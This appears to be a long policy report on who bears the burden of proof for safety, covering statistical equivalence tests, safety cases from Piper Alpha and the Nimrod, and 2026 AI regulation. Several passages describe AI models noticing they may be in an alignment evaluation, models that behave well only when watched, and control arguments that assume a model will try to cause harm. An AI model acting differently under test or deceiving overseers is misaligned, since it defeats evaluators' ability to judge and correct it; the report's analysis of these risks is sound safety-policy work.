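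Drug regulators have long used this method. The maker of a generic drug has to show the FDA that patients absorb about as much of it as of the original, normally by showing that the plausible range for the ratio of the two amounts lies between 80 and 125 percent. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because a trial with six patients might well miss a real one. The rule of three is also an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the pump's overdose rate is at least 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 treatments without an overdose are enough to reject it.

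Environmentalists might object that a margin lets officials declare some harm negligible. Adelman replies that the usual 5 percent significance level is just as arbitrary, and that an agency at least has to choose a margin openly. A more serious limitation is that the method applies to one study at a time. If a well-controlled experiment on rats and a less controlled study of factory workers give different estimates of a solvent's toxicity, the regulator can't use a significance level to decide which to believe.

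### When the trials are not like real use

The calculations so far depend on three assumptions: each trial is independent of the others, the test conditions resemble those of use, and any harm appears before the test ends.

Animal tests show how much it matters whether the errors in repeated tests are independent. Maertens and colleagues report that when laboratories repeated standard tests, the tests missed a toxic property about one time in three. If these misses were independent, a toxic chemical would pass two tests in a row only about one time in ten. But the chemical may pass because the test species does not react to it, and then repeating the test on that species will not reveal the toxicity. This is a real possibility, since results from different laboratory species agree only about 60 percent of the time.

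A test under the wrong conditions can make a technology look safer or more dangerous than it is. Van den Belt recounts a 1999 laboratory study in which monarch caterpillars died more often after eating leaves dusted with pollen from genetically modified maize. Greenpeace demanded an immediate end to growing such crops. Later research found no effect on monarch populations in the American Midwest, where farmers grew the maize on a large scale.

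Harm can also take decades to appear or to be recognized. According to Grandjean, American health officials in 1960 called for action when a child's blood contained 600 micrograms of lead per liter. Thirty years later, the threshold was 100. A 1960 study that counted only children above 600 micrograms would have missed most of the children lead was harming.

Proving directly that a catastrophe is very rare would take an impossible number of trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that a nuclear reactor has less than a 1 in a million chance per year of a major release of radiation, its builder would need 3 million reactor-years without one. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, and that record includes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and calculate the chance that enough parts fail together.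 If two backup generators each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million attempts. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, both will fail about once in 10,000. The tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 flooded most of the backup generators at once. Tests of single generators could not have revealed that weakness, so builders also need structured safety arguments about what the parts have in common.

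The second assumption fails if a product can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have produced more good results. Regulators found out after researchers measured the exhaust during ordinary driving.

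With AI models, this can happen without anyone planning it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This does not prove that the model behaves worse outside tests. If the same thought occurs just as often in real use, the tests may be representative. But unless evaluators can establish that, 30,000 clean tests limit only the model's failure rate in tests. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses and people who want to misuse it will search for inputs that make it fail.

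### A failure rate and a doubt about the whole technology

A low failure rate per use can still mean many failures. If hospitals use the pump 5 million times a year, the limit of 1 in 10,000 allows 500 overdoses. The regulator can at least calculate this number and decide whether the pump's benefits justify it. The error-cost rule uses a different quantity, the probability that something is wrong with the technology as a whole.

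Suppose doctors want to give one of two new drugs to a million people. The first kills 1 in 100 patients within days. The second has a 99 percent chance of being harmless and a 1 percent chance of killing every patient after twenty years. Each patient has a 1 percent chance of dying from either drug, so the expected number of deaths is 10,000 for both, but the first drug would kill close to that number while the second would kill nobody or everyone. In a trial of the first drug with 300 patients, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one would die from it. A five-year trial of the second drug would find no harm even with a million patients.

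A clean trial can lower the probability that a technology has a hidden fault, but only for faults that the trial could have triggered. Suppose 5 percent of new pump designs contain a fault that causes an overdose in 1 of every 1,000 treatments, and the rest contain none. After 3,000 clean treatments, the chance that this pump has the fault falls from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent. But if half of the faults appear only when the battery is several years old, and the manufacturer tested new pumps, the same trial lowers the chance only to about 2.7 percent. Another million treatments with new batteries would barely reduce it further. If the regulator will approve the pump only when that chance is below 1 percent, the manufacturer has to test it with old batteries.

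## How a safety case allocates the burden

By now the pump's manufacturer may have a record of 30,000 clean treatments, a further trial with old batteries and an engineer's estimate of how often two parts fail together. Somebody still has to work out whether these results together show that the pump is safe, and what to conclude if one of them is wrong. In several industries this is the developer's job, and the developer presents the result as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

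A safety case puts the burden of persuasion on the developer. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. The reason, according to The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research, is that regulators cannot control a company's safety from outside, so the company has to convince them that it is managing safety itself.

### The parts of the argument

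The *top claim* states what the developer wants to prove, for example that the pump gives an overdose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 treatments. The *context* states where and how people will use the pump, such as on adult wards, with trained nurses and with batteries less than two years old. The developer then divides the top claim into *sub-claims*: the software calculates the right dose, the pump shuts off if a part fails, and nurses notice when they have typed a wrong number. An *inference* explains why the top claim follows from the sub-claims. *Evidence*, such as trial results and maintenance records, supports the lowest sub-claims.

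Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) traces the notation to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument, in which a "warrant" connects the data to the conclusion. Without a warrant, even many good test results may do little to support the claim. For example, thirty thousand treatments on adult wards are weak evidence about newborns, who need much smaller doses.

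Dividing a claim into parts can make it look better supported than it is. Suppose a top claim depends on five sub-claims, all of which must be true, and the regulator is 95 percent sure of each. If the sub-claims are independent, the regulator should be only about 77 percent (0.95⁵) sure of the top claim. If they are not independent, the figure can be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. To be at least 95 percent sure of the top claim however the sub-claims are related, the regulator would have to be 99 percent sure of each one. This calculation is a useful check on overconfidence, but it leaves out any danger that nobody listed. NASA (2016) examined published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that they can give implausible results.

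### Where the burdens fall

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator or a company's board decides whether people may use the system. A regulator sometimes both reviews and decides.

| Step | Who has to produce what | What happens if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim and context | The regulator usually sets the required level of safety; the developer describes the intended use | The approval covers only the use described |
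| Sub-claims and inferences | The developer explains why the sub-claims are enough | The developer loses |
| Evidence | The developer supplies it | The developer loses |
| Review | The reviewer gives specific reasons for doubt | The developer need not answer a vague worry |
| Reply | The developer answers each reason, changes the system or narrows its use | The developer loses |

A *defeater* is a reviewer's specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. If nurses on one ward report a series of overdoses, their reports count against the top claim itself. If every pump in the trial had a new battery, the inference from the trial to ordinary use is doubtful. If the laboratory's flow meter was faulty, the regulator cannot rely on its measurements.

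The reviewer only has to point out that all the batteries were new, which may take an afternoon with the test records, and does not have to show that the pump is dangerous. The manufacturer then has to persuade the regulator that old batteries make no difference. It could repeat the trial with old batteries, redesign the pump to shut off when the voltage drops, or require hospitals to replace the batteries every year. As when a defendant pleads self-defense, each side may in turn need to find better evidence, but the burden of persuasion stays on one side, here the manufacturer's.

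The regulator then has to decide when the manufacturer has answered enough defeaters. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, holds that a compelling argument must be indefeasible, meaning that the people making it have considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change the assessment. That is a good ideal, but nobody can establish it directly, because people cannot list what they have failed to think of. A regulator could more realistically require an agreed method of searching for hazards and an answer to every defeater raised by the date of the decision, and reopen the case if another turned up later.

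### Piper Alpha and the move away from detailed rules

British nuclear regulation has used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The method came to offshore oil after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator of every installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

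Offshore safety law had until then relied heavily on detailed rules and inspections. Under this approach, a company must prove that it followed the rules. If they overlook a danger, such as a poor system for telling the next shift about a missing valve, the company can comply with all of them and still run an unsafe platform. When a company has to write a safety case, it must prove that the platform is safe enough, so it is also responsible for dangers the rules overlook.

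Buhl and colleagues think this division of labor makes sense where developers know much more than regulators, but they also list its drawbacks. Reviewing a safety case takes more judgment than checking whether a company followed a rule. Outsiders may not be able to read the case, and officials who depend on companies for information may become too friendly with them.

### The Nimrod and paper safety

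On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the plane, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss.

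Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told a conference of nuclear engineers how the Nimrod safety case failed. The case left 40 percent of the hazards open or without proper controls, including the one that later destroyed a Nimrod. Officials still signed it off during a slide presentation. The people who flew and maintained Nimrods had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

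The safety case had to show that the plane was safe, but the people involved assumed it was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown for over 30 years. They therefore saw an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, when it should have counted as a failure to meet the burden of proof. The long record was also less reassuring than it seemed, because crews had reported fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, the planes were getting old, and the air force was using them more heavily than before.

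Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long, obscure documents that treated trivial and catastrophic hazards alike. Auditors checked compliance with the procedure rather than the quality of the argument. Cullen had heard similar criticism at his inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, when a railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable if used properly.

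### Leveson's objection and the remedies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that even careful safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for signs that it is. The reviewer reads the argument in the order the developer chose and may start to do the same.

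In a 2014 mailing-list discussion headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson contrasted safety cases with a process that the regulator prescribes, in which the applicant has to follow set steps and so does not choose what the regulator sees. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it does not affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf. Set steps limit selective reporting only for the hazards they cover, so they have the same difficulty as detailed rules.

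Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, say that some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but they find the worry about confirmation bias credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

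A biased safety case is weak evidence because the developer of an unsafe system could have written one too. Suppose 1 in 10 systems is unsafe. Developers of safe systems write a convincing case 90 percent of the time, and developers of unsafe ones do so 60 percent of the time by selecting favorable results. A convincing case then lowers the chance that a system is unsafe only from 10 percent to about 7 percent. If independent critics expose most of the bad cases, so that only 10 percent of unsafe systems still have a convincing one, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

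Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short and having the armed forces write them with help from front-line crews. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) likewise recommends that safety case writers also ask why a system might be unsafe. For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) goes further, proposing that independent experts write a risk case against the system and that the regulator hear both sides, as in a trial. Regulators would fund the experts so that at least as much skilled work goes into the risk case as into the safety case. The critics would then have a burden of production and the money to meet it, while the developer would keep the burden of persuasion.

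Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. This historical correction is fair, but it is weaker as an argument against the proposal, because paying a second team to attack a document is quite different from renaming it.

### Four arguments about AI

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments an AI developer might use into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of a security company may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference).

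In an inability argument, an AI developer argues that its system could not cause a catastrophe even without any restrictions. Experts acting as attackers list ways it might cause one and design harmless substitute tasks, such as answering basic questions about biological weapons. The developer then trains the system on these tasks and checks that it still fails. Without this training, the system might fail at tasks it is capable of doing. The developer also has to show that the experts can find dangerous strategies as well as real attackers can, and that later improvements will not make the system dangerous.

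Clymer and colleagues consider such tests practical and potentially very strong evidence, but only for fairly weak systems. They expect a system able to do half of the cognitive work in a large economy to have some of the dangerous abilities too.

In a control argument, the developer claims that the restrictions around a system would stop it from causing a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer does not have to prove anything about how the system is inclined to behave, because they assume that it will try.

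A developer who makes a trustworthiness argument has to prove that the system behaves well even though it could do great harm. Good behavior in tests is not enough, since the system might behave well only until it has a better opportunity to misbehave, or might encounter situations in use that the tests did not include.

A deference argument relies on AI advisers that judge the system to be safe. The developer has to show that the advisers are competent and honest, which requires a separate trustworthiness argument. If the developer also built the advisers, the regulator comes close to letting the developer judge its own case.

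### From the argument to a decision

The process that Buhl and colleagues describe can run inside a company or through a regulator. Inside a company, one team writes the case, another reviews it, and senior managers decide whether to release the system. Having a separate team review the case makes mistakes less likely to be missed, but the managers who decide on the release also profit from it. The burden of proof is therefore much weaker than it would be if a regulator could refuse the release.

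Buhl and colleagues say developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can produce an adequate safety case. They wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to produce one for systems with much more dangerous capabilities, so under their rule developers could not deploy such systems until better science made a safety case possible.

Approval is also provisional. Buhl and colleagues want developers to update the case if, for example, users find a new way around the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors keep checking whether the argument still holds and revoke approval if it does not. Revoking approval works for a system that the developer runs on its own computers, but it does little once the developer has published the model and thousands of people have copies.

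Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think much of the work on AI has borrowed the name of the safety case and left out its foundations. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because they made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because test planes did not crash. AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished and argue that tests found nothing unacceptable. The York researchers fear that this could lead back to paper safety. They also point to a published template that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

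The safety case would start before training. To argue that a model will not help people make biological weapons, a developer might show that it filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, limited who could use it and watched for misuse after release. Someone would then have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. Starting early matters for the burden of proof because a reviewer may later doubt that the filter worked, and a developer that kept no records during training may be unable to answer.

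This criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who concentrate on the decision to deploy, than to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend developing the case from the design stage onward. The comparison with aircraft engines also has limits, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Careful decisions during development can therefore replace less of the testing on a finished model than on a finished engine.

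Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases do not say how much risk is acceptable. Some claim that a new system is no worse than an old one, even if nobody ever showed that the old one was safe. At most a tenth of the studies connected the claims to monitoring after deployment.

The paper's solution, published in January 2026, is a set of standard parts and templates. A developer chooses a type of claim, for example that a system cannot connect to the internet or that it is safe only with text from approved sources. The developer then adds a suitable type of argument and evidence. Each template must also include the threshold or comparison, the standards the evidence meets, and the events that require a new review.

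The last item affects who carries the burden after approval. Suppose a hospital's software relies on a model from another company, which updates it without notice. If any update ends the approval under the safety case, the hospital has to show that the new version is safe. Without that condition, critics may have to show that the update made the software worse. Templates make such omissions easier to spot, but people can also fill them in mechanically, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

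### Whose risk the top claim is about

Buhl and colleagues give the example of a safety case that aims to prove a system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer could prove this beyond doubt without saying who bears the remaining risk. A system that killed 500 people a year in separate accidents could meet this target, even if all of them came from the same poor district. The developer has to address how risk is distributed only if regulators set a further objective that requires it.

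The diagnostic software from earlier in the report has the same problem. If the top claim is that the software causes serious harm less often overall than present methods, the case can be complete, because the average rate falls from 4 to 2.4 cases per 1,000 patients. A reviewer may object that the rate rises from 4 to 10 for the 5 percent of patients with unusual scans. The objection is correct, but it is not a defeater, because the top claim is still true. The choice of top claim therefore determines which objections the company has to answer.

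Porter and colleagues propose an ethics assurance argument whose top claim includes these patients. The developer has to show that nobody affected by a system could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. To do this, the developer first examines the benefits, the risks and the limits on people's autonomy for each group separately, then makes an argument about justice that addresses how all three are distributed.

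Porter and colleagues use the example of a driverless taxi service. No group may bear only risk, so pedestrians must gain something, perhaps safer streets or cleaner air. People who bear risk and gain very little must receive more benefits or compensation. The service must not entrench existing inequalities, for instance by making travel more expensive for poor residents. If the company cannot prevent some people from bearing risk without any benefit, Porter and colleagues would not accept deployment.

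Representatives of the affected groups, including the most vulnerable, then discuss what is left with experts from several fields. Porter and colleagues considered asking them to reason behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, as if they did not know their own place in society, but found it more realistic to follow Scanlon and ask for a decision that each person could justify to the others. An independent participant, such as an ethicist, keeps the discussion focused on that aim. Somebody still has to judge which objections are reasonable, or any group could block any technology. The paper also leaves open how to measure many of the harms and how far along the supply chain to look.

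The diagnostic company could use part of this approach without attempting a complete ethical assessment. Suppose it adds a sorting program that sends unusual scans to two doctors instead of the diagnostic software. Hospital records already establish that two doctors together reduce serious harm among these patients from 4 to 3 per 1,000. A short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
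|---|---|
| Top claim | The software reduces serious harm overall and leaves neither group of patients worse off than present methods do |
| Context | Adult patients in hospitals where two doctors are available to read unusual scans |
| Sub-claim about the larger group | Serious harm falls from 4 to 2 per 1,000 |
| Sub-claim about the harmed 5 percent | Serious harm is no higher than the present 4 per 1,000 |
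| Evidence for the second sub-claim | Hospital records on readings by two doctors; a test in which the sorting program caught 90 of 100 unusual scans |
| Inference | Every patient belongs to one of the two groups, so if both sub-claims are true, neither group is worse off and total harm falls |
| Defeater | The program may miss more unusual scans than the small test suggests, and patients whose scans it misses face a rate of 10 per 1,000 |
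| Answer owed | Proof that the program misses few enough scans for the sub-claim to hold |

Let *m* be the share of unusual scans that the program misses. The rate of serious harm in the smaller group is then

3 × (1 − *m*) + 10 × *m* = 3 + 7*m* per 1,000,

which is no more than 4 if *m* is at most 1/7, or about 14 percent. The company can reply that its program missed only 10 percent, which gives a rate of 3.7. But with 100 scans, the 95 percent upper bound on *m* is about 16 percent, which gives a rate of 4.1. The reviewer has produced this defeater with a short calculation and no new data, and the company has to answer it.

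If the company tests 300 unusual scans and the program again misses 10 percent, the upper bound falls to about 13 percent and the rate falls to 3.9, so the sub-claim stands. Finding 300 such scans takes about 6,000 patients. A regulator who follows the difference principle would still want a stronger top claim, because the more cautious version of the software would give both groups a rate of 3.

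Patients with unusual scans might also point out something the engineers missed, such as a week's delay in treatment while they wait for two doctors. The safety case counts harm from delay only if the definition of serious harm includes it, which is a good reason to consult these patients before the company settles the top claim.

For every 100,000 patients whom hospitals treat while the company collects more scans, about 190 in the other 95 percent suffer serious harm that the software would have prevented. The company could shorten the wait by narrowing the context to hospitals where specialists already sort the scans by eye, if it can show that the specialists miss fewer than one in seven.

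## Who carries the burden for advanced AI

In 2023 Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, objected that some people who test AI models had begun to assume a company could release a model as long as outside evaluators found nothing wrong with it. This rule puts the burden of proof on the evaluators, and a danger they overlook won't stop the release. Wasil wanted the company to show beyond reasonable doubt that its model was safe, and a government or government-approved body to review the evidence.

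One critic replied that this rule, read literally, bans AI development, because nobody can prove that a model is safe. Wasil thought a burden of proof was quite different from a ban. The rule, like Attac's demand for "a total absence of risk" from modified crops, amounts to a ban only if no developer can meet the standard.

The same critic pointed out that nobody knew what good evidence would look like. A regulator might settle for a 6,000-page document that only a large company could write, or for proof of something narrow, such as that the model never produces racial slurs. Wasil admitted that researchers had no concrete answer yet, and said that companies should have to develop the tests and that everyone should err on the side of caution until they did. This would mean a temporary ban on any model whose dangers nobody can assess.

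Another reader worried that strict rules might hold back a responsible company and let a less careful one build the most powerful systems first.

In a separate online debate about pausing AI, one participant objected to a general requirement that developers prove safety. The participant argued that it assumes AI is dangerous before anyone has shown this, and that the same rule would have stifled many earlier inventions. Another proposed dividing the burden. Critics would first have to show that AI could in principle do great harm, which this participant thought they had done, and each developer would then have to show that its own system was safe. The Australian court in the Telstra case divided the burden in the same way.

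### Affirmative safety

Wasil and colleagues developed the proposal in *Affirmative safety* (2024). A regulator would list the risks that advanced AI poses to society and set a maximum probability for each. Developers would have to show that their activities keep the risks below these limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for a widespread loss of control over AI, 1 in 10,000 for a large increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock.

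These limits make the standard finite, but they are incomplete because the paper does not say what period they cover. They also apply to each developer separately. If ten developers each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of enabling a biological attack, and the risks were independent, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000 per year. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk has to divide that limit among the developers.

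No company can measure risks this small by testing, so *Affirmative safety* calls for three kinds of evidence: how the model behaves, what happens inside it, and how the developer trained it. The second kind is meant for models that behave well only when they think someone is watching. To show that its tools can detect such models, a developer might be given 100 models that answer identically in the test, an unknown number of which had learned to disobey when unobserved. It would have to pick those out from their internal workings alone. Success would be good evidence that the tools work, though a model that became deceptive by accident might look different inside from one that researchers made deceptive on purpose.

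According to the paper, no research on model internals was known by 2024 to have strengthened a safety argument much. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* (2026) still describes the methods as limited. Under the proposal, evidence about the company also counts, including its protection against theft, its safety culture and its plans for shutting down a dangerous model quickly.

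A developer of a weak model could meet such a burden by showing that the model lacks dangerous abilities. The ban that Wasil's critic feared would apply to models with dangerous abilities and safeguards that nobody can yet assess.

### The rules in December 2026

Existing laws are less demanding. Which models they cover depends mostly on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because this is easy to measure and roughly related to what a model can do. Many developers have also published frameworks describing which abilities they would consider dangerous and how they would respond.

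| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer | The developer | The developer for documents and reports; the state for violations | As in California | The company |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer rebuts the presumption of risk | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | As in California | Abilities the company has chosen |
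| Standard | Risks must be acceptable under criteria the developer sets and officials can question | The developer must follow its own published framework | As in California, with a more detailed framework | Whatever the company has promised |
| Default | Release, with a power to restrict or withdraw the model later | Release | Release | The company decides |
| Judge | The developer, then the European Commission | A court, if the attorney general sues | A state office and the courts | The company's managers |
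| Status | Duties since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, unless a law makes them binding |

The burden of persuasion in the European rule concerns which models are subject to extra safety duties. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and the duties apply unless its developer convinces the Commission that this particular model does not. Below that threshold, the burden falls on the Commission, which has to find that a model is capable enough to be covered.

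The Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfill those duties. Kodama and Chen (2026) report in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter and Meta had declined. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but it has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and can expect more requests for information.

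### Filing a document and persuading someone who can refuse

Suppose a company tests whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the results are inconclusive. In California, it may still release the model unless its own framework forbids this. It must publish information about its risk assessment and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But it does not have to convince anyone before the release, so it has a burden of production without a burden of persuasion.

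SB 53 makes a large company's published promises binding, so a company that promises little has little to violate. Kodama and Chen put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company in the upper tier. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. He thinks companies could do the same with risk reports, submitting one document to comply with the law and keeping another for real decisions.

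The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's later amendments dropped this and brought the law close to California's. New York will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's public records law will not cover these reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says that Illinois has a similar law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits. A compliance audit can establish whether a company kept its promises, but not whether those promises were good enough.

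There is a decent case for requiring disclosure first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure also gives legislators evidence they would otherwise lack, as the history of American chemical regulation suggests. But it does not settle what happens to a model whose test results are inconclusive.

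The European Code comes closer to settling who carries the burden. A company that signs may go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable under criteria it wrote in advance, and it must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, and the Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days with the model before release. The company still judges its own evidence first. The Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw the model but must justify the order, so remaining doubt tends to favor the company once the model is on sale.

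### Anthropic's promise to pause

Company frameworks once seemed likely to be stricter than the law. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to develop models above a certain level of danger until its security was good enough to stop most thieves from stealing them. This put the burden of proof on the company, which would pause development by default.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that tests had often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. In its new policy, Anthropic promised regular public risk reports and said it would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and saw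 a significant risk of catastrophe.

Critics replied that Anthropic had removed the promise just as it began to matter. In November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision when it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Anthropic's second reason is also a strange one for dropping a burden of proof, since a burden of proof is meant to settle what happens when tests are unclear.

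The first reason is stronger. A pause by one company may achieve little, and a company would have less reason to abandon its promise if it could bind its rivals to pause too. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a weaker promise that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This reverses Wasil's rule, because the company would have to be convinced of the danger, not just doubt that AI was safe. Mowshowitz asks why Amodei expects Anthropic to recognize the danger in time and then stop.

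Anthropic has since accepted some delay, postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems, and that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. These steps put the company at a disadvantage in a close race, but it can end them whenever it judges that it has done enough.

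### Prohibition until there is a consensus

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signers, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the prohibition to remain until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

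Requiring scientific consensus and public support places a burden of proof on the whole technology. Wasil's rule allows one company to win approval for one model, whereas no company could produce a scientific consensus by itself. The main argument for such a demanding standard is that an uncontrollable superintelligence might cause an irreversible disaster. The requirement for public support also takes account of consent, which the laws in the table largely ignore. Consent matters here because a few people would decide to create a danger that everyone would face.

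It is less clear how the prohibition could end. Scientists would have to agree on the safety of systems that nobody was allowed to build, using theory and experiments on weaker ones. They might manage this, as engineers calculate the safety of a reactor before building it, but the statement does not specify who would decide that a consensus existed. If nobody had that authority, a few determined skeptics could make the prohibition permanent, or a government could declare a consensus when doing so served its interests.

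Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would permanently forbid AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. No evidence of safety would lift the permanent ban, so that part of the act does not set a burden of proof.

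### Amodei's plan for a government that can say no

Amodei opposes both a pause and a ban, but his proposals became much stronger during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained why Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so strict rules might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought this had changed after Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He compared advanced models to airplanes and wanted the government to block any model that failed safety tests.

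The June essay accepts, in effect, that critics have met the trigger. Details in the accompanying *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published as a set of options, determine who would lose if the tests were inconclusive. Developers would have to test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An independent evaluator would publish a review. The government agency could then act if the developer had not done the required work, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if either the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

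One of the options, called "cabined discretion", would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. In the earlier example of the model with inconclusive tests, the company has filed every document, and a qualified evaluator with full access reports that nobody can tell how much the model would help an amateur. The agency could not block the model, because nobody has found a significant risk and so no violation has occurred. Under another option, the agency would have to go to court, where it would presumably have to prove its case. Under either option, the company has a heavy burden of production, while the burden of persuasion stays with those who want to block the model.

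The plan Amodei published on November 30 would shift more of the burden to developers. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the company, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and thresholds that tie progress in capabilities to progress in safety. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, explains that under the plan the government could block training as well as release, and that a qualified agency could stop a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a license to train.

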